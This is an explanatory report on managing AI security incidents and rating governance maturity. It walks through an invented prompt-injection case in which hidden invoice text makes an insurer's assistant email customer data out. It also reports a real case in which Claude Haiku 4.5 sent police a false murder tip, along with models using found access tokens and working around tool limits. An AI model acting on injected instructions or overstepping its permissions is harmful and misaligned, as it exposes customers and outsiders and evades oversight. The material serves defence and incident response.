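The following example is invented. At 9:00 on a Tuesday, the industry's sharing centre warns the insurer that criminals are sending out repair invoices with hidden instructions in white text, which tell any AI assistant that reads them to email customer records to an outside address. The analyst confirms that two other insurers reported the attack independently and that one of them supplied the wording of the instructions. She opens a case at 9:40.

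The analyst first searches the inventory for systems that read documents from outside and finds 12 of the 40. Five of these can also send data out. She finds four by searching their permitted actions for the word "send". The fifth, a research assistant for underwriters, only "opens web pages", but a hidden instruction could make it put private data into the web address it requests. She catches it because her list of every route by which data can leave includes web requests.

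The security team restricts the five in this order:

| System | Outside text it reads | Private data it can reach | How data could leave | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice assistant | Garages' invoices | Names, addresses and vehicles on open claims | Email to any address | Drafts only |
| Broker assistant | Brokers' emails and attachments | All customers' policies | Email to any address | Drafts only |
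| Research assistant | Web pages | Unfinished quotes for large businesses | Requests to any web address | Ten approved sites |
| Recruitment assistant | CVs | Other applicants' files | Calendar invitations | No invitations |
| Complaints assistant | Customers' complaints | The complainant's own file | Email to the complainant | Drafts only |

The broker assistant could leak the most data, but the invoice assistant is secured first because criminals are already using that route. Each restriction blocks a way for data to leave but lets the systems keep reading, so staff still get summaries and drafts. The mail server and the network enforce the restrictions, because an instruction added to the prompt would be open to the same attack.

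The other seven systems, including the claims assistant, keep running. A hidden instruction could still make them produce a false summary or draft, so their owners get a two-line warning. Because inventory entries can be wrong, an engineer spends the afternoon checking the live permissions and network routes of all 12 systems.

### Searching the logs and testing the fix

Next, the insurer needs to know whether the attack has already worked. In the past 90 days the five systems have read 62,000 documents, far too many for people to check. The security team runs three searches:

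1. It looks for the exact wording from the warning. This finds one invoice, whose instruction the assistant had ignored.
2. It compares the text that software extracts from each file with the text visible on the page. They differ in 310 files, mostly because scanners add an invisible text layer.
3. It lists messages and web requests that went to addresses the insurer had never used before, and finds 540.

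Two documents with hidden text led directly to a message to a new address. One is harmless because the garage had changed its email address. The other is a differently worded invoice that arrived 19 days earlier, and the assistant obeyed it by sending out the details of 11 customers. Staff then check the other 846 entries on the two lists, which takes about 14 working hours at a minute each.

A search can miss cases if its scope is too narrow, as happened with Anthropic's first scan in July. For its wider search, Anthropic began with a simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan, about 2% of the total. The insurer can copy that design, because its search for new outside addresses needs few enough resources to run on all 40 systems, including the 28 that supposedly never read anything from outside.

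The permanent fix for the invoice assistant is a mail server rule that lets it write only to garages in the supplier register, using a template with fixed fields. Testers try the rule on a copy of the system filled with made-up customers. They replay the invoice that worked and add 200 new ones with varied instructions. The model follows the instructions in nine of the 201, and the mail server refuses all nine messages. The fix passes even though the model can still be fooled, because the test is whether any customer's data gets out.

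The testers also run 300 genuine old invoices through the new version. Four fail because the garages' addresses have changed, so a clerk will have to handle such cases.

One person decided to remove the ability, but three people must sign before it is restored. An engineer who did not build the fix confirms that it passed the tests, the data officer confirms that the system can read only what its task requires, and the business owner accepts the remaining risk. In this case, the recruitment manager decides that automatic invitations saved very little time and does not ask to have them restored.

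| Step | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the warning | The message arrives, Tuesday 9:00 | The analyst opens a case, 9:40 | 40 minutes |
| Find the systems | 9:40 | The duty officer has the list of five, 10:00 | 20 minutes |
| Restrict them | 10:00 | A test message from the last of the five fails, 11:30 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Search the logs | Tuesday 11:30 | Staff have checked every entry on the lists, Wednesday 17:30 | 30 hours |
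| Build and test the fixes | Wednesday 17:30 | The last test ends, Friday 14:30 | 45 hours |
| Sign and restore | Friday 14:30 | The first real message goes out, 16:00 | 1 hour 30 minutes |

The times should come from computer records, since people who reconstruct an emergency from memory tend to round in their own favour. The restriction step ends when a test message is refused, because an engineer can change a setting that has no effect. The first interval to shorten is the two and a half hours between the warning and the last restriction. The table leaves out the 19 days before the warning, when the insurer's own monitoring failed to detect the leak, so that period needs its own entry in the case record.

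### Keeping evidence when an AI system is involved

Because one invoice attack succeeded, the security team is now responding to an incident rather than taking a precaution. Before anyone repairs or restarts the assistant, the team should copy the evidence to a place where neither the assistant nor its developers can change it, and record a hash of each file.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How organisations lose it |
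|---|---|---|
| Prompts, including the operator's standing instructions | What the system was supposed to do | Developers edit the instructions and keep no old version |
| Retrieved text and attachments | Where the malicious instruction came from | The index updates, or someone deletes the original file |
| Outputs | What staff or customers read and may have relied on | The application saves only the last draft |
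| Tool calls, with their content, result and identity | What the system did, and on whose behalf | The log records that an email went out but not its text |
| Model version and settings | Whether other systems have the same problem | The contract names a family of models, and the supplier updates it without notice |

Investigators cannot recreate this evidence by repeating the question, because a language model may produce different outputs from the same input. They also should not treat the model's explanation of its own behaviour as evidence, because the explanation will be plausible whether or not it matches what happened.

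### Revoking credentials or rolling back the model

The security team should revoke a credential at once if it appeared in any text that the model read or wrote, or if the logs show uses that nobody can explain. This causes little disruption when credentials last 15 minutes. Revoking the model supplier's key is more disruptive because it may stop several systems, but a team that has practised replacing the key can do it quickly. In the invoice case, the model never received a credential, and the assistant used its own email access within its permissions. Removing that access was therefore more useful than issuing a new password.

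Rolling back to an earlier model helps when the new one introduced the fault, for example through poisoned training data or an update that changed the model's behaviour. The provenance ledger should identify the last version trained before the bad data was added. A rollback does little against prompt injection, because the older model will read the same injected instructions and may be more vulnerable to them. It is also possible only if someone has kept the old version, so an organisation that buys its model should ask how long the supplier keeps retired versions available.

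### Whom to notify, and when

The insurer should tell the system's owner, the CISO and the privacy staff within the hour. It needs to tell the 11 customers what the assistant sent out so they can watch for fraud. It also needs to send the sharing centre the new wording and tell the garage that criminals used its name. The model's supplier may want the example for its own defences, but its copy should leave out the customers' details.

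Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law (the UK has its own version), an organisation usually has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach that puts people at risk. The 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. If staff find the malicious invoice at 11:00 on Wednesday, the deadline is Saturday morning. The first report can be incomplete, with details to follow, so an unfinished investigation does not justify a delay.

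No general law covers every harm an AI agent can do to outsiders, so an organisation needs its own deadline for telling them what happened. A day after discovery is reasonable. The first message only has to include what the system did, when it did it, how to find the traces it left, and whom to call.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was about a killing and had a witness form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the site gave no description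 of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the case on 9 October, along with other cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, or got around limits on its tools. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. Their system had marked it as spam, and no detective saw it.

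Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to the timeline in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic gives the date as 8 October, when the two sides met. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, though the delay was 81 days by its own dates.

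Detection was slow because of the order in which Anthropic read its logs. The review that began in July started with cybersecurity tests and reached "lower-risk" ones last, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Starting with the cybersecurity tests made sense because they had produced the worst incidents, but an agent that can fill in forms on random public websites can affect strangers whatever the test is about. Anthropic would probably have reached this test sooner if it had ranked the logs by what each system could do to outsiders.

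The delay also left time for similar mistakes. Novaknown cites press reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, 19 of them in August, while the tip was still unread. The State Department processed none of them.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and submitting "anything destructive". They did not rule out sending forms. A list of forbidden actions will nearly always leave something out, so a list of permitted ones is safer for an agent on the open web. The network can enforce much of this list by letting the agent read any page but blocking submissions to unapproved sites. It can distinguish most form submissions from page loads because they use a different type of request. Some forms use the same type, so the block would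 need testing.

A monitor can likewise miss whatever its designers did not think of. After the July incidents, Anthropic built one that steps in when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But the model that sent the tip had internet access by design and had no need to escape, so this monitor might well have let the form through. Anthropic has since built tools that, in its own tests, blocked all the cases in its October report. This is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that the tools would block the next unexpected action, because the developers already knew those cases. The company has also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

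According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in the report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server directly. An organisation that runs agents can check its logs for this pattern. An alarm should be triggered when an agent succeeds by another route after a request is refused, or when the logs show a credential that the organisation did not issue.

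The escalation failed separately from the detection. According to the police, Anthropic shut down the testing process that caused the problem on the day it found the tip. It then told the department "as soon as our technical review was complete". Checking first had some merit, since a mistaken report would have wasted detectives' time, and Anthropic had several other agencies to inform. But the company already had the text of the tip and the time of submission, which should have been enough for the police to find it. The nine-day delay would have mattered if a detective had been following up the false sighting.

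Anthropic accurately describes the real-world impact as minimal, but Novaknown objects that this was due to the police's spam filter and not to anything on Anthropic's side. Organisations should grade an incident by what could plausibly have happened as well as by what did, or they will learn nothing when luck prevents harm. Nearly everything outsiders know about the model's side of the case also comes from Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but argued that it shows the need for independent verification.

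### Where the groups want different things

Investigators want to keep every log, while privacy staff want to keep as little personal data as possible, and both have good reasons. The insurer's logs record injuries, addresses and bank details, but a rule deleting all text after 30 days would have destroyed the wording of the Philadelphia tip six weeks before anyone looked for it.

One workable rule bases retention on what a system can do. The insurer keeps the full text for 12 months if the system reads outside documents or takes actions, and for 30 days otherwise. For every system, it also keeps a 12-month record of the time, identity, tool and document identifier, without the text. Two people must act together to open the full text, and an incident suspends deletion. One drawback is that a thief who breaks into the log store could get a year of customers' letters. Another is that if investigators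 need to examine a system with the shorter period after its text has been deleted, they will know that it did something but not what it wrote.

Security staff and business owners disagree about how quickly to block. Under the rule in the invoice case, the duty officer could remove any one ability from any system for 24 hours without asking. After that, the owner and the CISO decided together, and the restriction stayed if they could not agree. Letting it lapse automatically would have suited the business better, but an attacker could then have waited for it to end.

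This rule can create a lot of extra work. During the three days of restrictions, the insurer's staff sent about 900 messages by hand, which took 60 hours at four minutes each. The work was justified because the search found a leak, but most warnings will be false alarms, and some of those will take just as many hours. The security office should therefore have to report the hours spent on its false alarms, because otherwise it has little reason to be selective.

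Secrecy is harder to settle, because a sharing centre or supplier may give the analyst a warning on condition that she does not pass it on, while the owner of the affected system wants to know why it has stopped working. Anthropic had a similar problem in October, when it withheld the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That protects them, but gives other organisations with the same weaknesses less information.

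The analyst can split each restricted warning in two. One part contains the source, the victims and the evidence, and stays with her and the CISO. The other goes to the owner and lists the affected system, the change needed, the deadline and her confidence in the warning. She writes this second part the same day and, where she can, agrees the wording with whoever supplied the warning. If the conditions on sharing the warning forbid even this, the security team makes the change itself and gives the owner a date for an explanation. Owners who receive only the second part have to act on warnings they cannot judge, and they will do so willingly only if earlier warnings turned out to be justified.

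### Signs that the process exists only on paper

- The analyst has sent out reports for six months, and nobody has changed a permission, a network route or a data source because of one.
- She has to email someone to find out what is in the inventory.
- The inventory lists 40 systems, but the security team has issued credentials to 53.
- The data officer hears about an incident from a customer.
- A system gained a new tool in May, and its last review was in February.
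- Nobody has ever restricted a system without its owner's consent, although the policy allows it.
- The minutes of the weekly meeting record who attended but not who has to do what.
- Every response time in the last exercise is a round number.

A lack of changes is not always a bad sign, because a small company may go half a year without a warning that applies to it. Recorded reasons for doing nothing should therefore count too. The organisation should not reward the analyst for the number of changes, because she could raise it by recommending trivial ones.

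An auditor can check how well the three functions work together by tracing two examples. She picks a warning from the last quarter and follows it forward to a changed setting or a written reason for making no change. Then she picks a permission that the security team recently removed and traces it back to whatever prompted the removal. If staff can explain both only from memory, the groups may still be cooperating well, but the arrangement will last only as long as those people stay.

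## Scoring an organisation's maturity

An auditor who traces one warning and one permission learns how the insurer's three groups handled two cases. But boards and customers usually want a grade for the whole programme that they can compare with last year's. A maturity model provides that grade on a scale of levels, based on how complete, repeatable and tested the organisation's practice is.

The US government has used such a scale for years. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), an inspector general or outside auditor evaluates each agency's security every year, using five levels from CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025).

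| Level | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | Reacts to events, without formal policies |
| 2. Defined | Has written policies but does not follow them consistently |
| 3. Consistently implemented | Follows its policies but lacks measures of whether they work |
| 4. Managed and measurable | Collects such measures across the organisation and acts on them |
| 5. Optimized | Works in a routine, repeatable way and updates it as threats change |

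The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules, considers level 4 and above effective. An inspector general may judge a programme effective at a lower level if that level suits the agency's risks. Inspectors were still using the scale this year, for example in Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026).

### Policy, installation, performance and harm

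A high maturity level may rest on any of four different claims, so it doesn't prove that an organisation is safe, though people often read it that way. Suppose the insurer promises to cut off any AI agent within five minutes.

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The policy exists | A signed document with the five-minute limit | Nobody has built a way to do it |
| The control is installed | The identity service can revoke a credential | Some systems never check whether a credential is still valid |
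| The control works when tested | The agent's last successful request came three minutes after the order | The test covered one agent on a quiet morning |
| Harm falls | Losses are lower than they would be without the control | Luck or fewer attacks may explain the drop |

The federal scale does not require a reduction in harm at any level. Level 2 requires little more than the policy, and level 3 requires staff to follow it. Level 4 comes close to the third claim, but an agency can measure its controls diligently and find that many work badly.

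Although harm is what matters, it is a poor measure of one organisation's maturity because serious incidents are rare. If the insurer had two serious incidents last year and one this year, the drop may be due to chance. Even if the average stayed at two a year, about 41% of years would have one or none. Better logs can also make a programme look worse by revealing incidents that nobody would have noticed before.

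### Models for the three functions

C2M2 covers cybersecurity as a whole. It came from the US energy industry, but any organisation can use it. The Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model, Version 2.1* (2022) contains 356 practices in 10 domains, such as access, suppliers and incident response. An organisation gets a separate level from 0 to 3 in each domain. To reach a level, it must perform every practice in that domain at that level and below.

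For the inventory of equipment and software, level 1 requires a list, in any form, of the important items. Level 2 adds items that an attacker could exploit, along with details such as each item's owner. Level 3 requires a complete list that staff update regularly and whenever a system changes. The higher levels also require better management, including written procedures at level 2 and tracking of results at level 3.

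Every practice counts, but an answer of "largely implemented" is good enough. An organisation could therefore reach level 3 in every domain with a small gap in every practice, and an attacker needs only one of those gaps. A low level does not always mean poor work. The Department of Energy accepts that talented staff can get excellent results in an ad hoc way, but those results are hard to repeat once the staff leave.

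The *Cyber Threat Intelligence Capability Maturity Model (CTI-CMM)* applies the same structure to threat intelligence. Version 1.3, from January 2026, keeps C2M2's ten domains and adds one for fraud and abuse. It focuses on how well analysts support the people in each domain. The insurer's analyst might discover that she helps the engineers who fix software flaws but has never spoken to the staff who choose suppliers.

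Users of CTI-CMM score themselves. According to Intel 471's *CTI maturity assessment*, the full version has 195 practices and takes about two hours. That is about 37 seconds per practice, too little time to look up evidence. In the web version, Cosive's *Assessment Dashboard*, users can also exclude practices they consider irrelevant. This is sensible for a company with no factories, for example, but excluding a practice the organisation is weak in can raise its score, so an assessor should read the list of exclusions first.

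An alternative is to score the intelligence itself. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* does this partly by depth, rating knowledge of how attackers behave as deeper than a list of network addresses.

Data management has its own maturity models, such as DCAM from the EDM Council, a trade association, but they focus mainly on making data reliable and useful to the business. For security, the insurer could start with a question added to the federal metrics in 2025, which asks how well an organisation keeps inventories of its data and of the information that describes it. For provenance records, level 2 would mean having a written rule that every dataset needs one. At level 3, staff would follow the rule everywhere, and at level 4 they would also count the missing records and fix the causes.

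### Three attempts at a scale for AI

*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) proposes five levels for companies whose staff use personal AI accounts at work: prohibition, awareness, guardrails, integrated and optimised. Its coverage score is the share of seven kinds of technical control that a company has. These include tools that find sensitive data, stop staff from pasting it into outside services, or block certain websites. A company has none of the seven at level 1, one at level 2, three at level 3, six at level 4 and all seven at level 5.

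They then estimate a gap, the share of protection in existing frameworks that a company cannot enforce on personal accounts:

gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × coverage)

At level 3 the gap is 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × 3/7) = 0.47, and at level 5 it is 0.08. This fall illustrates the belief that more controls mean less risk, but it cannot be evidence for that belief because the formula assumes it. Bello and Hastings acknowledge that coverage rises "by construction" as a company adds controls, which forces the gap to shrink. When they varied some of their assumptions, the gap still shrank, but they point out that the equations guarantee this too.

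The score also gives full credit for a tool that scans only some of the company's data. Bans do badly partly because the model treats them as having no technical controls, though a real ban may be better enforced. In one of the paper's cases, a community bank blocked unapproved AI sites after an employee uploaded customers' Social Security numbers to an AI application.

*AGL-1* takes a simpler approach, with seven questions and a description of a weak and a strong answer to each. Three of them are:

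| Question | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| Do we know which AI systems exist? | The inventory depends on surveys | Staff update it whenever they set up or release a system |
| Can we reconstruct how the AI produced an answer? | Staff rely on partial logs and screenshots | Linked records cover sources, prompts, tools and approvals |
| Can we limit and interrupt agents? | Agents inherit broad permissions | Each agent has its own identity, limits and record of actions |

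The organisation scores 0 if the control is not visible, 1 if it is documented but manual, 2 if selected systems have it, and 3 if it is a reusable control for the whole enterprise. These signals have the advantage of being concrete enough for two assessors to compare their findings. But the score measures how widely a control is used, so a faulty control that every system shares would still get a 3. *AGL-1* describes itself as a reference model, not an empirical benchmark, and leaves a proper maturity model to future work.

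Kurtz and Krawiecka offer a four-phase roadmap for non-human identities that takes more than two years. Within six months, an organisation should have a register with over 80% "completeness confidence" and a named owner for over 90% of active AI identities. Within two years, over 95% should have cryptographic identities, which software can verify without a shared password.

An assessor can check targets like these if she knows what total each percentage is based on. Suppose an organisation has 100 AI identities, but its register lists only 80, of which 72 have owners. Staff would report that 90% have owners, although 28 of the 100 have no known owner.

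Kurtz and Krawiecka draw on vendors' and practitioners' maturity models, and state that nobody has tested the roadmap in a prospective long-term study. Such a study would compare organisations that adopt the roadmap with similar ones that do not, following both from the start. It would have to allow for size, since large companies can afford higher maturity levels and attract more attackers.

None of the three proposals comes with evidence that independent assessors would give the same organisation the same score, or that organisations with higher scores resist attacks better. A useful and fairly cheap first study would have two assessors score thirty companies separately, then have testers who have not seen the scores attack those companies' systems. Public data from existing models is limited. The Department of Energy promises on its *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2)* page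 that it never collects results from the free self-evaluations it runs. This encourages honest answers, but nobody can compare those results with later breaches.

### What happened when reviewers checked self-ratings

Until 2023 the British government asked its departments to rate themselves against minimum security measures. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) describes the resulting data as limited and subjective. Officials used that data to estimate that 25% of government organisations met the minimum in 2022.

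The government then introduced independent reviews. In the first year, 35 departments assessed 72 systems they considered critical, and reviewers checked 58 of them. The data showed significant gaps in basic work such as tracking equipment, monitoring it and planning for incidents. Computer Weekly reports that an official later told MPs that relying on self-assessment had probably been unrealistic.

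The old ratings gave little indication of which systems were weak. This was a larger problem than any overrating by departments, since the 25% estimate was already unfavourable. The reviews also used a more detailed standard, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

### Turning three levels into one number

Suppose the insurer is at level 4 for data, 3 for controls and 1 for intelligence. The average is (4 + 3 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2.7, and the lowest level is 1.

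The average misleads when the functions depend on each other. With intelligence at level 1, the insurer may miss a warning about a poisoned dataset, and then its excellent provenance records won't help. A company with levels of 3, 3 and 2 has the same average but would probably respond better. Raising data from 4 to 5 also lifts the insurer's average as much as raising intelligence from 1 to 2, so managers may be tempted to improve whatever is easiest. Rounding the average to 3 would also label the whole programme "consistently implemented" even though its intelligence work is improvised. OMB has stopped automatic rounding in federal evaluations.

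An organisation's weakest level can hide changes in its other functions. If the insurer's controls fell from level 3 to level 1, its weakest level would still be 1. The weakest level is also misleading when the function it describes matters little to the organisation. A small firm that uses one chatbot bought from a supplier may reasonably rely on that supplier's warnings and stay at level 1 for threat intelligence.

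Real scores can be just as uneven. FedScoop reports that in fiscal 2025 the US Small Business Administration reached the top level for incident response, level 3 in three domains and level 2 in six. The average of 2.6 hides both the agency's strength in handling incidents and its weakness in managing access. OPM OIG (2025) gave the government's personnel agency an overall level of 2, based on a weighted average of ten domains.

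The insurer's board should see all three levels, each beside its target. The lowest level is usually the best guide to what to fix next. An average is more useful for tracking broad trends across many similar business units.

### Checking a claim by sampling

A bank with 600 AI systems might claim that each one has its own credential. If an assessor checks 20 at random and 18 pass, the sample's pass rate is 90%. Because the sample is small, the 95% Wilson interval is wide, running from about 70% to 97%. (The method is designed to produce intervals that contain the true rate in about 95% of samples.) Across the bank, that range corresponds to about 18 to 180 failing systems.

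If 180 out of 200 passed, the interval would narrow to between 85% and 93%. To support a claim that at least 95% of systems pass, the assessor would need a random sample of 59 systems with no failures, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. The insurer has only 40 systems, so it may as well test them all.

The calculation assumes that the systems are chosen at random. If system owners choose, they will tend to offer the ones they are proud of. Appraisals under the CMMI Institute's models use a randomly generated sample of projects partly for this reason. The assessor should also draw from credential and payment records, because the inventory may omit some systems.

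Even a random sample can mislead in two other ways. Twenty systems that share one identity service may all pass or fail together, in which case the assessor has in effect tested one component. Failures also differ in importance, so a 90% pass rate can hide a serious risk if one of the two systems that failed, of the twenty, can send payments. It is better to test every system that can move money or send out confidential data, and to sample the rest.

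### Tests that fit into a day

An assessor can learn a lot about a claimed level from a few practical tests, most of which take under an hour.

| Test | Function | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke a test agent's credential and keep sending requests with it | Controls | The last success falls within the promised time |
| Change one character in a copy of an approved dataset, then start a training run on it | Data | The run stops and somebody gets an alert |
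| Remove a test user's access to a document, then keep asking the assistant about it | Data and controls | The assistant stops using the document within the promised time |
| Pick five AI credentials and five AI invoices | Data and controls | Each leads to an inventory entry with the right owner |
| Put a harmless file on a test machine and send the analyst a mock warning with its hash | Intelligence | She finds the file and lists the systems that could load it |
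| Choose one thing an agent did last month | All three | Staff reconstruct it from records without asking the developers |

The tests need the owners' permission and somebody ready to stop them, and they should run on test copies where possible. The CISO should know the date, but the staff who respond should not, or they will prepare.

Suppose the assessor orders the revocation at 10:00. An engineer cancels the credential at 10:04, but the claims database never checks for revocation and keeps accepting it until it expires at 10:13. The insurer misses its five-minute limit by eight minutes, even though it has a policy and an installed control. If the database checked for revocation, the time would drop to about four minutes.

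A failure like this disproves a claim that the control always works. If the control passes, the assessor should repeat the test with other agents and at night, because one pass shows only that it worked once.

Morgan (2026) suggests a useful way to record such results. Each control has an owner, a list of the evidence it needs and a schedule for checking it, and the assessor marks it as supported, partially supported or unsupported. The five-minute promise would be partially supported. The scheme is conceptual and also needs testing in real companies. However, it records the reason for a verdict, which a single maturity level does not.

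### Whether scoring is worth the trouble

Maturity scores are most useful for planning. They give the CISO and the board a shared vocabulary, and the list of missing practices can become next year's work plan. The Department of Energy recommends setting a target for each domain based on risk, and warns that aiming for the top level in every domain may not be worth the cost.

Scores can show progress too, if the questions, the scope and preferably the assessor stay the same. The federal metrics gained a governance function and five new questions in 2025, so a change in an agency's score that year may partly reflect the new questions. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because each company decides what to include and how generously to score itself.

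The strongest complaint about maturity scores is that they reward paperwork. An organisation can reach level 2 on the federal scale with documents alone, and a manager whose bonus depends on the level will probably write those first. Agencies and inspectors general have told GAO that some of the federal metrics are not useful, according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*. OMB now encourages inspectors to assess the practical effect of weak controls, not only whether controls exist. Some paperwork is still useful. For example, a written revocation procedure helps whoever is on duty when the usual engineer is away.

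On balance, maturity levels are worth using inside an organisation, as long as nobody's pay depends on them, but they are weak evidence for outsiders. A customer whose supplier claims level 4 should ask for the times from its last three revocation tests. A supplier really at that level should have them ready, because collecting such measures separates level 4 from level 3.

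## What surveys and breach data show about current practice

A maturity level describes a single organisation, so evidence about general practice comes mostly from surveys, which are funded mostly by companies that sell security products. The most detailed source is a yearly study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. IBM pays for the study and publishes it.

### IBM's study of 602 breached organisations

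IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) announces this year's results, which cover breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that Ponemon's researchers held 3,558 interviews across 16 countries and regions and 17 industries. It also notes that IBM sells the identity, encryption and automation products that the findings favour.

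Ponemon recruits a new group of organisations every year and matches it to earlier groups by industry, headcount, location and size of breach. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) acknowledges several weaknesses in this method. The researchers choose organisations by judgement rather than at random, so margins of error do not apply. They have not tested whether organisations that decline to take part differ from those that do, and they believe the sample leans towards organisations with better security programmes. They also exclude very small and very large breaches; this year's breaches ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026).

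| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| Policy still in development | 22% | 33% |
| No policy | 41% | 35% |
| Strict approval process for AI deployments | 45% | 38% |
| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| AI governance frameworks | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing (red teaming) | 22% | 25% |
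| Coordination between governance and security teams | Not asked | 19% |
| Security incident involving an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Security incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |

The fall from 37% to 32% does not show that any company dropped its AI policy, because the table covers different companies each year. Even if both samples had been random, chance alone could easily produce a change of about five points. The rises in AI incidents and shadow AI incidents are too large to be explained by chance, although they may partly reflect wider use of AI or better detection.

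The 2025 figures in the rows from approval processes to red teaming cover only the 37% of organisations that had an AI policy. Of those organisations, 45% had strict approval processes, 34% did audits and 22% did red teaming, which is about 17%, 13% and 8% of the whole sample, respectively. These are minimums, because some organisations without a policy may do the same things. Press accounts present the 2026 percentages as shares of all organisations. If they again cover only organisations with a policy, the whole-sample figures for 2026 would be about 12%, 9% and 8%, respectively, and the only apparent improvement, in red teaming, would disappear.

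The 19% figure for coordination is the most relevant one here to the process in which data, security and intelligence staff share records, because it is the only one that measures whether such groups work together. It probably understates cooperation somewhat. Respondents could tick several practices from a list, and Emerging Europe notes that leaving one unticked does not mean that the teams work separately. In some organisations one team does both jobs, so there is nothing to coordinate. Even with a generous allowance for this, most of the sample would still have no coordination that respondents thought worth mentioning.

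IBM's claim about spending plans compares percentages with different bases. In May, Ponemon went back to the same organisations, and 456 replied. Of these, 356 knew about the hacking abilities of the newest AI models, and 85% of that group, or about 303 organisations, planned to spend more on security. IBM contrasts this with the 64% of the original sample that planned to spend more after their breach. But the share among all 456 could be anywhere from 66% to 88%, depending on what the other 100 planned, so the increase might be large or almost nothing.

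### The claim that 92% lacked access controls

The study's most quoted AI finding is that 92% of organisations with an AI-related incident lacked proper access controls for AI, compared with 97% in 2025. This figure means little without the equivalent figure for organisations that had no such incident. If that were also 92%, the finding would show no link between missing controls and incidents.

IBM reports that 40% of the whole sample applied access controls to AI models and data. Combining this with the 92% and the 21% incident rate gives these approximate numbers.

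| | With access controls | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations (of 602) | 241 | 361 |
| Had an AI-related incident | 10 | 116 |
| Incident rate | 4% | 32% |

There are good reasons not to believe this reading, which implies that organisations without controls had incidents nearly eight times as often as those with them. That would be a huge effect for such an ordinary measure.

The 92% refers to *proper* controls, which the report says include role-based access and multifactor authentication, while the 40% refers to access controls of any kind. An organisation with only a weak password on its AI system could therefore count as lacking controls in the first figure and having them in the second. If half of the 116 organisations were in that position, there would be 68 incidents among the 241 organisations with some kind of control (28%) and 58 among the 361 with none (16%), so controls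 would appear to do harm instead of good. The two rates would be equal if about 40 of the 116, roughly a third, were in that position.

Hindsight makes this sort of mismatch likely, because Ponemon interviews people after the breach. Someone who knows that an intruder got into their company's AI system will rarely describe its access controls as proper, whereas someone at another company with identical controls and no incident has no reason to doubt them.

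The sample also contains only organisations that had some kind of breach, which can create a difference where none exists. Suppose 1,000 companies have AI access controls and 1,000 don't, but the controls are useless, so attackers breach 20 companies in each group through an AI system. The companies with controls are larger and attract more attacks of other kinds, which breach another 180 of them, compared with another 80 in the other group. Among breached companies, AI incidents would then affect 20 out of 200 with controls (10%) and 20 out of 100 without (20%), so the useless controls would seem to halve the risk. The bias can also run the other way, since companies with good security overall may have fewer breaches of other kinds. Organisations that barely use AI also complicate the comparison, because they may have neither controls nor AI incidents.

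Access controls can still justify their cost, because an assistant cannot leak a file it cannot open. But a budget request should not claim that they make an organisation "eight times safer". Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026) overstates the evidence when it says the study "proves" that governance failure is driving costs. It then recommends the company's own product for controlling AI's access to data. A better study would ask breached and unbreached organisations the same narrow question about a date before the breach, such as whether each AI system required a second login factor.

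Compromised applications, plug-ins and the interfaces that connect them accounted for 27% of reported AI incidents, and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI also accounted for 27%. These are ordinary weaknesses in the systems around the model, and the insurer can look for them with tools it already has.

The costs for each type of attack are less reliable. IBM puts model inversion at $6.07 million and prompt injection at $5.89 million, but such averages are based on few cases. In 2025, 13% of 600 organisations, or about 78, had an AI incident. Of those, about 13 (17%) had a prompt injection and about 19 (24%) a model inversion. Specialists also disagree on what "inversion" means, so interviewees at those 19 organisations probably did not all mean the same thing by it.

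### Why incident rates differ so widely

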